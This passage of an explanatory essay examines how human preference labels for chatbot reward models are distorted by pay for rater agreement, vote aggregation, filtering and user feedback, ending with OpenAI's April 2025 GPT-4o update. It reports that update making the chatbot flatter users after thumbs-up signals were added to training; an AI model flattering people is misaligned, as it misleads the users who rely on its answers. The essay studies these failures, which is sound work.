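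Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias has been removed or has shifted to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The set may not resemble what the chatbot writes after training. To check for a shift, a lab has to train against the corrected reward model, or at least use it to pick the best of many answers, and then measure other features besides the one it tried to fix. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Such evidence is also missing for the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested the corrected reward models but didn't train a chatbot with them.

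A vendor or product team will usually measure what its customer complained about. If the customer complained about length, the vendor or team has little reason to pay for a second measurement that might show a fall in accuracy.

### Keeping the questions that models miss

Selecting questions can raise the error rate of a dataset even when nobody trains a model on it. Suppose a company collects 1,000 exam questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. AI models miss 10% of the 950 questions with correct keys, or 95. They are also marked wrong on 95% of the 50 with wrong keys, or about 48, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. If the company wants a hard exam and keeps only the questions that models were marked wrong on, it has about 143, and one in three has a wrong key, up from one in 20 in the original set.

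Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions released in 2025, used a filter of this kind, rejecting questions that leading models could answer. Later that year, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. With the miss rates in the example, an original error rate of only 4% would produce that figure. But the writers were trying to stump the models, so the models probably missed far more than 10% of the sound questions. If they missed half, the original error rate would have to be about 18%. The final figure alone is therefore weak evidence of how careful the writers were.

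These are answer keys, so an expert can check them against the literature. A lab that kept only the preference comparisons its reward model predicted wrongly, hoping to focus on difficult cases, would collect careless labels in the same way, but it would have no literature to check them against.

### Taste or incentives

Labels may favor long or confident answers because of someone's incentives or because raters simply like such answers, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could randomly assign similar raters to different pay terms or time limits and show them the same pairs of answers, with each pair differing in one feature. If the preference shrank when raters had more time and less pay at risk, incentives would explain at least part of it. If the preference stayed the same, taste would be the more likely explanation.

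None of these studies does all of this. Ho and colleagues randomized pay, but their proofreaders looked for spelling mistakes rather than choosing between answers. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers with researchers, who had more reason to check facts but may also have known more and were testing their own hypothesis.

The single-feature pairs come closer to separating shortcuts from taste. Most of the people who judged them earned about $15 an hour and had to justify each choice in writing, which makes skimming harder. These judges disliked added length and jargon, which suggests that raters who favor these features in ordinary comparisons may be using them as shortcuts. They still liked structure, so that preference looks more like taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment go against the majority and prefer paragraphs to lists. This also fits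 a difference in taste, although lists are easier to skim and some people may skim more than others.

Juzek and Ward leave open several explanations for raters' preference for overused words, including the raters' age, their dialect of English and hurried reading. They discarded nearly half of their ratings, mainly because people had failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, and the preference remained in the rest. This counts against the explanation that raters clicked without reading. However, the speed check removed only ratings made in less than 40% of the minimum time needed to read the text, so many raters who skimmed could have passed.

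A vendor could run the missing experiment during ordinary work. Suppose raters on the normal deadline choose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, and the vendor wants to know whether this falls to 60% when they have twice as long. With about 1,200 comparisons in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 6,800 in each group to detect whether extra time removes the whole 2.4-point preference for overused words. The first experiment would be a small addition to a $500,000 contract, but if the vendor found an effect, it would have shown its customer that the vendor's own deadlines were distorting the labels.

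## Paying raters to agree with one another

A vendor needs evidence to convince a client that its labels are good, and the cheapest evidence is that its raters agree. The vendor only has to give some items to a second person and count the matches. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They report that teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality, and that teams like it because it is easy to calculate and doesn't require a correct answer. A client can also understand a figure such as 90% without looking at the labels.

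A high agreement rate suggests that labels are reliable, meaning that another rater would probably give the same ones. It doesn't show that they are valid, or measure what the client wanted to know, because raters who misread an instruction in the same way also agree. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful for preference labels.

These problems exist even if the vendor only measures agreement. Once pay or future work depends on agreement, raters also have a reason to increase it, and the easiest way is to choose the response they expect other raters to choose.

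### Guessing what other people will choose

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes described newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice. To win, readers had to ignore their own taste and pick the faces that others would probably pick. The others were doing the same, so each reader had to guess what the average reader expected the average choice to be. Keynes used the example to explain why professional investors study one another instead of the long-term value of what they buy. He added that it is safer for investors' reputations to "fail conventionally", because those who ignore the crowd look rash even when they succeed.

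Raters whose pay depends on agreement are in a similar contest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of ways to pay for answers that nobody can check, calls such schemes "disguised guessing games". Suppose a rater thinks the blunt answer to the panicking presenter is better but knows that 70% of colleagues prefer the warm one. If colleagues answer honestly, choosing the blunt answer will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time, and choosing the warm one will match 70% of the time. If every rater in the minority therefore chooses the warm answer, the vendor records unanimous support for an answer that 30% of its raters like less.

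The survey mentions one exception. Some raters wrongly assume that most others share their opinion (the false-consensus effect), and they will answer honestly because they expect to match. This protection probably weakens with experience, because raters learn more about what the others think from each score.

Agreement schemes can still produce useful data. In the ESP game (2004), two players saw the same picture and scored points when both typed the same word. Players labeled more than 100 million images this way. But a player who recognized a woodcock might type "bird" because the other player might not know the species, as Waggoner and Chen point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014). They prove that paying for agreement can bring out common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. It can't be relied on to bring out what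 only one of them knows.

### What happens to an expert

That is a problem for a lab that hires experts for knowledge other raters lack. Suppose a vendor collects comparisons between a longer answer, A, and a shorter one, B. A is better on 80% of items, and every rater knows this rate. Each rater also forms an impression of which answer is better. An ordinary rater's impression is right 60% of the time and an expert's 90%, whether A or B is better.

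Out of 100 items, B is better on 20. B looks better to an ordinary rater on 12 of those 20, but also on 32 of the 80 where A is better. So when B looks better to the rater, it is better only 12 times out of 44, or 27%, and a rater who gives an honest best guess answers A every time.

B looks better to an expert on 18 of the 20 items where it is better and on 8 of the 80 where it isn't. When B looks better to the expert, it is better 18 times out of 26, or 69%, so the honest answer is B. But the other raters will all answer A. If the vendor pays for matching them, the expert will be paid only for answering A. The expert therefore answers A too, and the vendor gets no benefit from the expertise.

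| Rater | Correct answers | Agreement with ordinary raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater | 80% | 100% |
| Expert who answers honestly | 90% | 74% |
| Expert who answers to match | 80% | 100% |
| Person who picks the longer answer without reading | 80% | 100% |
| Person who clicks at random | 50% | 50% |

On a team of ordinary raters, the honest expert is the most accurate but appears to be the worst. A vendor that required 75% agreement, as in the earlier example, would pay the expert nothing. The check catches someone who clicks at random but gives a perfect score to someone who never reads. Ordinary raters have little reason to read either, since their impressions never change their answers.

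The reward model also loses information. Honest experts would choose A on 74% of items, and the other 26% would show when a shorter answer is better. If everyone always chooses A, the data contain no such exceptions. No finite score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula fits unanimous labels, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

Hiring a few more experts wouldn't solve this. An expert who favors B expects another honest expert to choose B about 65% of the time (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1). Answering honestly therefore earns more than choosing A only if more than about 76% of the other raters are honest experts. Keynes similarly thought it made a vast difference to a market whether serious investors outweighed those playing the guessing game. Even an all-expert team would agree on only 82% of items if everyone answered honestly, compared with 100% if they all chose A.

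A statistic that corrects for chance agreement can reveal the problem, but only if the vendor records whether raters chose the longer answer. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, notes that good practice includes accounting for how common each label is. If the vendor records each choice as "longer" or "shorter", two people who always choose the longer answer agree no more often than chance would predict. But if the software shuffles the answers and the vendor records "left" or "right", each label makes up about half the data, so chance agreement is only about 50%. The people who always choose the longer answer then get a perfect corrected score of 1, while the honest expert gets 0.48 against them.

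### How raters can settle on a worse answer

Waggoner and Chen describe a case where the answer everyone gives is usually wrong, unlike in the expert example, where it is usually right. In a version of their case with chatbot answers, the blunt answer is better on 60% of items and the warm one on 40%. The first rater always knows which is better. The second recognizes 25% of items as clear wins for the blunt answer but can't distinguish among the other 75%. The warm answer is better on slightly more than half of those (40 out of 75), so it is the second rater's honest guess for all of them.

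1. When the first rater sees that the blunt answer is better, there is a 35 in 60 chance that the second rater will choose the warm one. The first rater therefore chooses the warm one too.
2. The first rater now chooses the warm answer on every item.
3. The second rater expects this and does the same, even on the items where both know that the blunt answer is better.

The raters agree every time and are right 40% of the time. Real raters may not reason this far ahead, but they could reach a similar result by gradually adjusting their answers.

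Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show how rewarding agreement could lead graders to give every essay the same mark, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Suppose the pass mark is 0.1 on a scale where the average essay is at 0. A grader who earns a reward for agreeing with a colleague judges an essay to be at 0.11, just good enough to pass. Because essays are more often near the average, the colleague's impression is likely to be slightly lower, and the chance that the colleague passes the essay is only 48%. The grader is therefore more likely to earn the reward by failing it. Once several graders do this, the effective pass mark rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders have the same incentive to fail essays just above the new mark. Eventually, everyone fails every essay. If the pass mark starts below the average, they end up passing every essay instead.

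The result is mathematical, and it assumes that graders respond to small differences in expected pay. If it applies to chatbot raters, their labels would become less reliable on borderline cases first. For example, if most answers follow a safety rule and raters earn more when they agree on whether an answer breaks it, they would stop reporting minor violations before they stopped reporting obvious ones.

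### The 2012 impossibility theorem

Della Penna and Reid (2012) prove in *Crowd & Prejudice* that an algorithm for aggregating labels can't always work out from the labels alone which raters know what they are doing. If raters share a "prejudice", meaning an impression that has nothing to do with the correct label, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone reports it, so no rater can do better by changing only their own behavior.

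In one example, a professor has teaching assistants grade exams but doesn't grade any. The assistants work separately, and the professor trusts those who agree with the others. If the assistants expect their colleagues to favor neat handwriting, each has a reason to favor it too, even those who know the subject. A lone assistant who graded honestly would disagree with the rest and look uninformed.

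No algorithm can fix this, because it receives only the grades, and two sets of exams could receive identical grades for different reasons. In the first set, every assistant knows the subject and grades honestly, and they all pass the same 70%. In the second, every assistant grades by handwriting. A good algorithm should accept the first group of assistants as informed, but it would then wrongly accept the second group too.

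The theorem covers algorithms that work under favorable conditions, when most raters are informed and honest and the others guess at random. It assumes that raters answer at the same time and care only about being classed as informed, for instance because that brings them more work. Real people have other motives, and in the die-rolling experiment described earlier, most workers didn't lie much even when nobody could check their reports. But a few honest raters would make little difference, because the algorithm would class them as uninformed.

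The formal model also assumes that the prejudice gives no information about the correct label. Length in the expert example violates this assumption because the longer answer is usually better. Raters there have a similar incentive, but they converge on a weak clue instead of a useless one. In the model, each rater also gets a separate random draw of the prejudice, whereas the handwriting example works because everyone sees the same page. With separate draws, raters would match more often by always giving the most common answer, which would be just as uninformative.

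The algorithm in the proof uses only the raters' reports, and an aggregator with outside information could do better. Given that longer answers should win 80% of the time, it could detect a problem if they won every time, though not which labels to change. Della Penna and Reid show that a small set of gold questions is enough to remove the bad equilibrium, because raters who report the prejudice will get them wrong. The aggregator can then judge other raters by comparing their labels with those of the raters it has checked, if they labeled some of the same items. Information about what the prejudice is can help in the same way.

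The theorem proves that the bad equilibrium exists but doesn't show that raters will reach it. Della Penna and Reid suspect that raters are more likely to settle on whichever signal is more predictable, the prejudice or the informed signal, but they didn't test this. Waggoner and Chen later extended the result to almost any way of paying for answers that nobody can verify. Some payment rules make the bad equilibrium less attractive than honesty, but they can't remove it.

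### Reviewer scores and consensus meetings

Much of the pressure to conform comes from the threat of losing work. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that workers with insecure jobs often put compliance with the client ahead of their honest opinion to avoid losing money. They also describe how projects select raters for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. A dissenting rater can therefore lose future work as well as a bonus. The review covers academic papers on many kinds of labeling, so it doesn't show how common this pressure is in commercial preference data.

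Munir and colleagues also describe a newer kind of agreement, between an AI model that suggests a label and a person who checks it. Workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because rejecting it takes more thought. A vendor could count this as agreement between two judges even if the worker barely looked at the item.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways US data workers lack control over their work. In its survey of 160 workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The respondents may be less satisfied than most data workers. But an undertrained worker who worries about money and has no clear standards has good reason to copy whatever the reviewer approved last time.

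A rater in the role Coyne calls extension learns the job by learning to predict a well-informed reviewer. Copying the reviewer is a problem when the lab wants evidence that its own staff don't have, because the reviewer's mistakes then spread to the whole team.

In September 2025, Google's contract raters described a more direct way of reaching agreement to the Guardian. Raters who have given different ratings hold consensus meetings, where they try to settle on one. These meetings can improve a label, because a rater who has checked a claim may correct the mistake of one who hasn't.

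The accuracy of the final labels depends on who gives way. Suppose the honest expert and an ordinary rater from the earlier example discuss the 26% of items they disagree on. If the expert always prevails, 90% of the final labels are right. If the ordinary rater always prevails, 80% are right, and if they toss a coin for each item, 85% are. The vendor can report 100% agreement in all three cases. A rater may give way to a good argument, but also because the other rater is more senior or more tasks are waiting. If the vendor kept the original ratings, the client could at least see how often the raters had agreed before discussing the items.

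### Where agreement checks work

The best argument for agreement checks is that they catch careless work with little effort. On items where nearly all careful raters choose the same answer, a vendor needs only a few dozen comparisons to spot someone who clicks at random. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds that patterns of disagreement can help researchers find and improve unclear instructions.

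Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, items that are impossible to label, subjectivity and the raters' identities. These problems need different remedies. More training may reduce errors, for example, but won't settle matters of taste. A vendor that pays for agreement gives raters a reason to hide the disagreement that would help it tell these problems apart.

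Even so, making raters think about one another's answers can improve their work. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis. Workers were more accurate when they had to think in advance about their peers' responses and had money at stake. The other incentives generally had weak effects.

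Different tasks probably explain the contrast with the expert example, where thinking about other raters led the expert to give a worse answer. If any careful reader can find the correct answer, it is also the best prediction of what a careful colleague will say, so thinking about colleagues gives a rater a reason to read closely. The same applies to the proofreading bonus that Ho and colleagues tied to other workers' findings, because whether a word is misspelled doesn't depend on who reads it.

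A theoretical result in *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) states that paying for agreement can bring out honest answers when most people hold the correct one. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) relies on a condition about beliefs, roughly that each rater thinks their own answer is the one another rater is most likely to give. A chatbot's failure to follow a simple instruction would usually meet both conditions, since most careful raters would notice it and expect others to notice too. A medical error that only a specialist would recognize meets neither. On questions of taste, the belief condition holds for people in the majority but fails for those who know they are in the minority.

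A typical batch of chatbot comparisons contains all three kinds of item, and a vendor usually can't sort them in advance. If it pays raters for agreement across the whole batch, it may get more careful work on the obvious items and less honest answers on the rest. Both changes would raise the agreement rate, so the client would see only an improvement.

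## Dropping raters and combining votes into one score

After the labels are collected, the aggregator still has to decide which raters to keep, what to do when they disagree and how to turn the remaining votes into a score.

### Weighting votes by reliability

When several raters have judged the same pair, the simplest rule is majority vote. If seven out of ten choose the warm answer to the panicking presenter, the dataset records "warm" and omits the other three votes. Every vote counts equally, so two careless raters can outvote a careful one.

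Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to give reliable raters more weight. They were working on patient records, which contain errors even though nobody may know the true answer. Their method estimates the answers and the raters' error rates together. Software documentation from Toloka, a data vendor, describes two steps, which alternate:

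1. Estimate the correct label for each item, taking account of each rater's estimated error rates.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those estimates and update the error rates.

In a simplified version with two possible labels, a vote from a rater with estimated accuracy a has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 at an estimated accuracy of 90% and 0.41 at 60%, so one vote from a 90% rater outweighs five from 60% raters.

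This works well when a correct answer exists. In a test on simulated raters in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. But *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels" because it infers a rater's reliability from agreement with other raters.

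Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs. In 50 pairs one answer is plainly better, and everyone chooses it. The other 50 differ only in tone, and seven raters always choose the warm answer while three always choose the blunt one. If the method starts by treating the majority's choices as correct, the three dissenters appear to be right 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip, so their votes get a weight of zero. If 60 of the 100 pairs were about tone, their apparent accuracy would be 40% and their weight −0.41, so their votes for the blunt answer would count as evidence for the warm one.

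Something similar happens with real ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to two datasets where dozens of people had judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Although the raters often disagreed, the method assigned one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognized a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, treating many sincere "safe" votes as mistakes. Kohli points out that this doesn't prove the raw votes are more correct, since the method was designed to find a single answer and did so.

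*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods recovered the larger group's answers accurately, but recovered fewer of the smaller group's answers as the groups disagreed on more items. The paper's own method estimates a separate answer for each group and recovered most of both groups' answers. However, it needs to know which group each rater belongs to, so whoever combines the votes has to decide which differences between people matter.

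### Filters that remove dissenters

Aggregators can also remove raters altogether. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which the spammers were known. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other contained survey responses from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers.

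On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming nobody was a spammer. On the safety ratings, two of the filters helped a little if they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters.

Most of the real spammers gave labels that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. The filters, however, are designed to catch erratic answers, so a sincere dissenter can look worse than someone who always clicks "no". Fleisig and colleagues found only two suitable datasets among the 22 they considered, so the 5% figure is a rough guide. Suitable datasets are scarce partly because researchers rarely keep the spam they remove.

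Some preference datasets lose far more than that. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor's quality checks included removing the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. This figure counts annotations, not raters, and the published dataset doesn't show how much of the discarded work reflected carelessness and how much reflected dissent.

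### How filtering raises agreement

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes its filtering in more detail. Three to five raters scored most pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those scores were still more than two points apart. They averaged and rounded the three scores, and did not train on the 22% of pairs where the result was zero. Keeping the closest scores and dropping the pairs with wide disagreement raised agreement among raters from 0.489 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878.

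Some of that increase was inevitable. If five raters flipped coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement from random votes. The wider scale weakens this effect, but the final agreement figure is still partly a result of the filtering.

The researchers wanted raters to look harder for differences, so they didn't let them declare a tie. But rounding the average vote created ties anyway. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one majority became "no preference" and the pair dropped out of training.

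Public leaderboards let people vote for a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties made up 30% to 40% of comparisons in three datasets of such votes. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1% to 3%. A tie may therefore be poor evidence that two models are equally good, since models of very different quality can both answer an easy question correctly.

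In a larger Nvidia dataset, the raters' vendor may have influenced how strongly they expressed their preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that Scale AI's raters usually gave clear preferences, while those from another vendor, Translated, more often called an answer only slightly better. The researchers suggest that Scale may train its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also mention that Translated handled the multilingual questions, which may have been easier and produced more similar answers. Such training would make commercial sense, because slight preferences in opposite directions average out to zero, and the customer excludes those pairs from model training.

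Nvidia can reasonably say that its filtered data works, because a reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference ranked first of more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024. But every question in that test has one response designated as better, so a high score doesn't show how the model handles questions people disagree on.

### Some answers have no belief behind them

A filter can remove real opinions as well as responses that don't reflect one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place responses on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which people give only because the task requires an answer. Next are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. These carry some information but change with the context. At the other end are genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over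 time and across different wordings. The researchers treat measurement faults, such as a rater misunderstanding the task, separately.

In PRISM, their first dataset, some people rated the same exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. These counts cover only inconsistent responses, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

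In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

No method of combining votes can recover a belief the rater never had. Ratings of 10, 50 and 100 average about 53 whether or not the raters believed them, and a reward model can learn that number as easily as any other.

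The choice of filter for removing inconsistent raters can determine the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Compared with simulated panels of five drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

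Their measure of inconsistency may also lead the filter to favor strict raters over discriminating ones. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt 95 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives a low score to a question about avoiding self-harm and a high score to a request for instructions, even if both of the second person's scores reflect firm beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

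A company that wanted a more cautious chatbot could adopt this filter, describe it as quality control and get stricter labels.

### Disagreements that training ignores

Most disagreement about chatbot answers seems to come from differences in taste or from unclear questions. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters preferred opposite answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight.

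The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements, many of which had several causes. The most common cause was differing preferences about how long or detailed an answer should be, which played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample. Formatting and unclear prompts were also common causes. Errors in the answers played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 14% of the MultiPref sample. A filter that treats all disagreement as error will therefore often remove differences in taste.

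A reward model could reflect such divisions by giving the two answers similar scores. But a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings put the answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual vote instead were slightly worse than chance at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

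AI graders also picked winners whether or not people agreed. On MultiPref, one did so in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. A chatbot that asks for clarification or refuses a borderline request can therefore lose a test for a choice many people would have supported.

### The winner depends on what else people compare

Even an aggregator that keeps every vote has to choose which answers people compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a mixed group's choices ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average share of support against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often.

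The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. So if every pair of answers appears equally often, the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

Suppose raters compare a warm answer (A), a plain one (B) and a blunt one (C). Sixty percent rank them A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike the warmth and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Support against A | Support against B | Support against C | Average |
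|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (plain) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (blunt) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins with an average of 70%, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's, which wrongly implies that 58% of raters prefer B. If the aggregator removes C, only the direct comparison between A and B remains, and A wins by 0.41. With the weak training penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), the ideal trained model would give B about 21 times as often as A if C is included, and A about 58 times as often as B if C is removed.

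Whoever chooses which answers people compare can therefore choose the winner. Even without removing C, the aggregator can move A back into first place by collecting more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair.

A lab might deliberately choose B as a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But whether B wins shouldn't depend on how often raters saw a blunt answer that nobody ranked first.

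Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Contractors may not care enough about the finished chatbot to do this, but users with a political or commercial interest might. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that public leaderboards have the same weakness.

The effect is harder to predict in reward models. A typical preference dataset has only two answers to each prompt, so people never compare a full set of alternatives. The mix of answers across prompts can still affect the scores, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

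Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person, recording only how many people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may miss money they need for college. The researchers prove that no method using only such comparisons can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit.

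### What it costs to keep the disagreement

A single score is convenient for both labs and vendors. The lab needs a number for its training algorithm to maximize, and its managers need to know whether the new model beats the old one. A vendor can deliver and invoice one label per item, and an agreement figure of 0.878 is easier to sell than 0.489. If labs and vendors kept raters' disagreements in the data, they would also have to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow, which neither may want to do.

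Recording the spread of opinion also takes more raters. Kohli trained models on a language task for which 100 people had judged each item. Training on the spread of votes worked better than training on the majority's answer alone, and Kohli tested how much of that improvement remained with fewer votes.

| Votes per item | Benefit for predicting how votes divide | Benefit for identifying contested items |
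|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

At 50 cents a label, 10,000 items would cost $5,000 with one vote each, $50,000 with ten and $100,000 with 20. Expert raters would cost far more. The numbers could differ for chatbot answers, because Kohli mainly studied labels for whether one sentence follows from another.

A lab could instead collect many votes on a sample of its pairs and train a reward model to predict a range of scores. Zhang and colleagues built such models, which chose the preferred answer about as accurately as ordinary reward models. Given one pair from MultiPref that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, their model identified the disputed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a standard Bradley–Terry model. Their model did better than chance but still missed many disagreements.

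Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a safety benefit. They trained reward models on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer and used the low end did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

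Checking whether raters have stable opinions can be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, although a full study with retests and interviews would raise the cost by at least half.

When a vendor has already collected several votes per item, keeping them costs almost nothing. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref originally included only the combined labels, although their creators had the individual votes. Zhang and colleagues later released those votes with the creators' support.

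## User feedback in commercial chatbots

Ordinary users who judge a chatbot's answers have no reviewer to satisfy and no pay at stake, which removes several of the distortions described so far. But the company collecting their judgments profits from use, so it has a direct incentive to treat whatever increases use as a sign of quality.

### What each signal records and who is missing

The most familiar form of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which few users give. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart users could add to an answer. Such data leave out everyone who read an answer without reacting. Suppose 10,000 people read a flattering answer, and 4,000 like it while 6,000 dislike it. If 2% of those who like it press thumbs-up and 0.5% of those who dislike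 it press thumbs-down, the company records 80 votes in favor and 30 against, or 73% approval.

People who dislike flattery may also stop having the conversations where it appears. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online posts, describes some who reacted to sycophancy by using the chatbot only for practical tasks.

Side-by-side choices are closer to ordinary preference labels, because the user sees two answers to the same question. ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI had used the results to train its GPT-4o model. The results leave out users who skip the comparison, and those who respond choose before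 trying the advice.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of the chatbot to a random group of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. This includes users who never press a feedback button. However, the test is often short, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group. The test also leaves out people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by its advice, such as the other person in a user's argument.

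Return visits, or retention, cover silent users over a longer period. But a user who solves a problem and has no reason to come back counts as a loss, and one who can't stop using the chatbot counts as a success. Retention is also slow to measure, so companies look for faster signals that predict it. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly for this reason. When the share of a new user's messages with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to react and to return.

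### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape how the models behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

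Before launch, the update scored generally well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm this. The company went with the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on April 25.

The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

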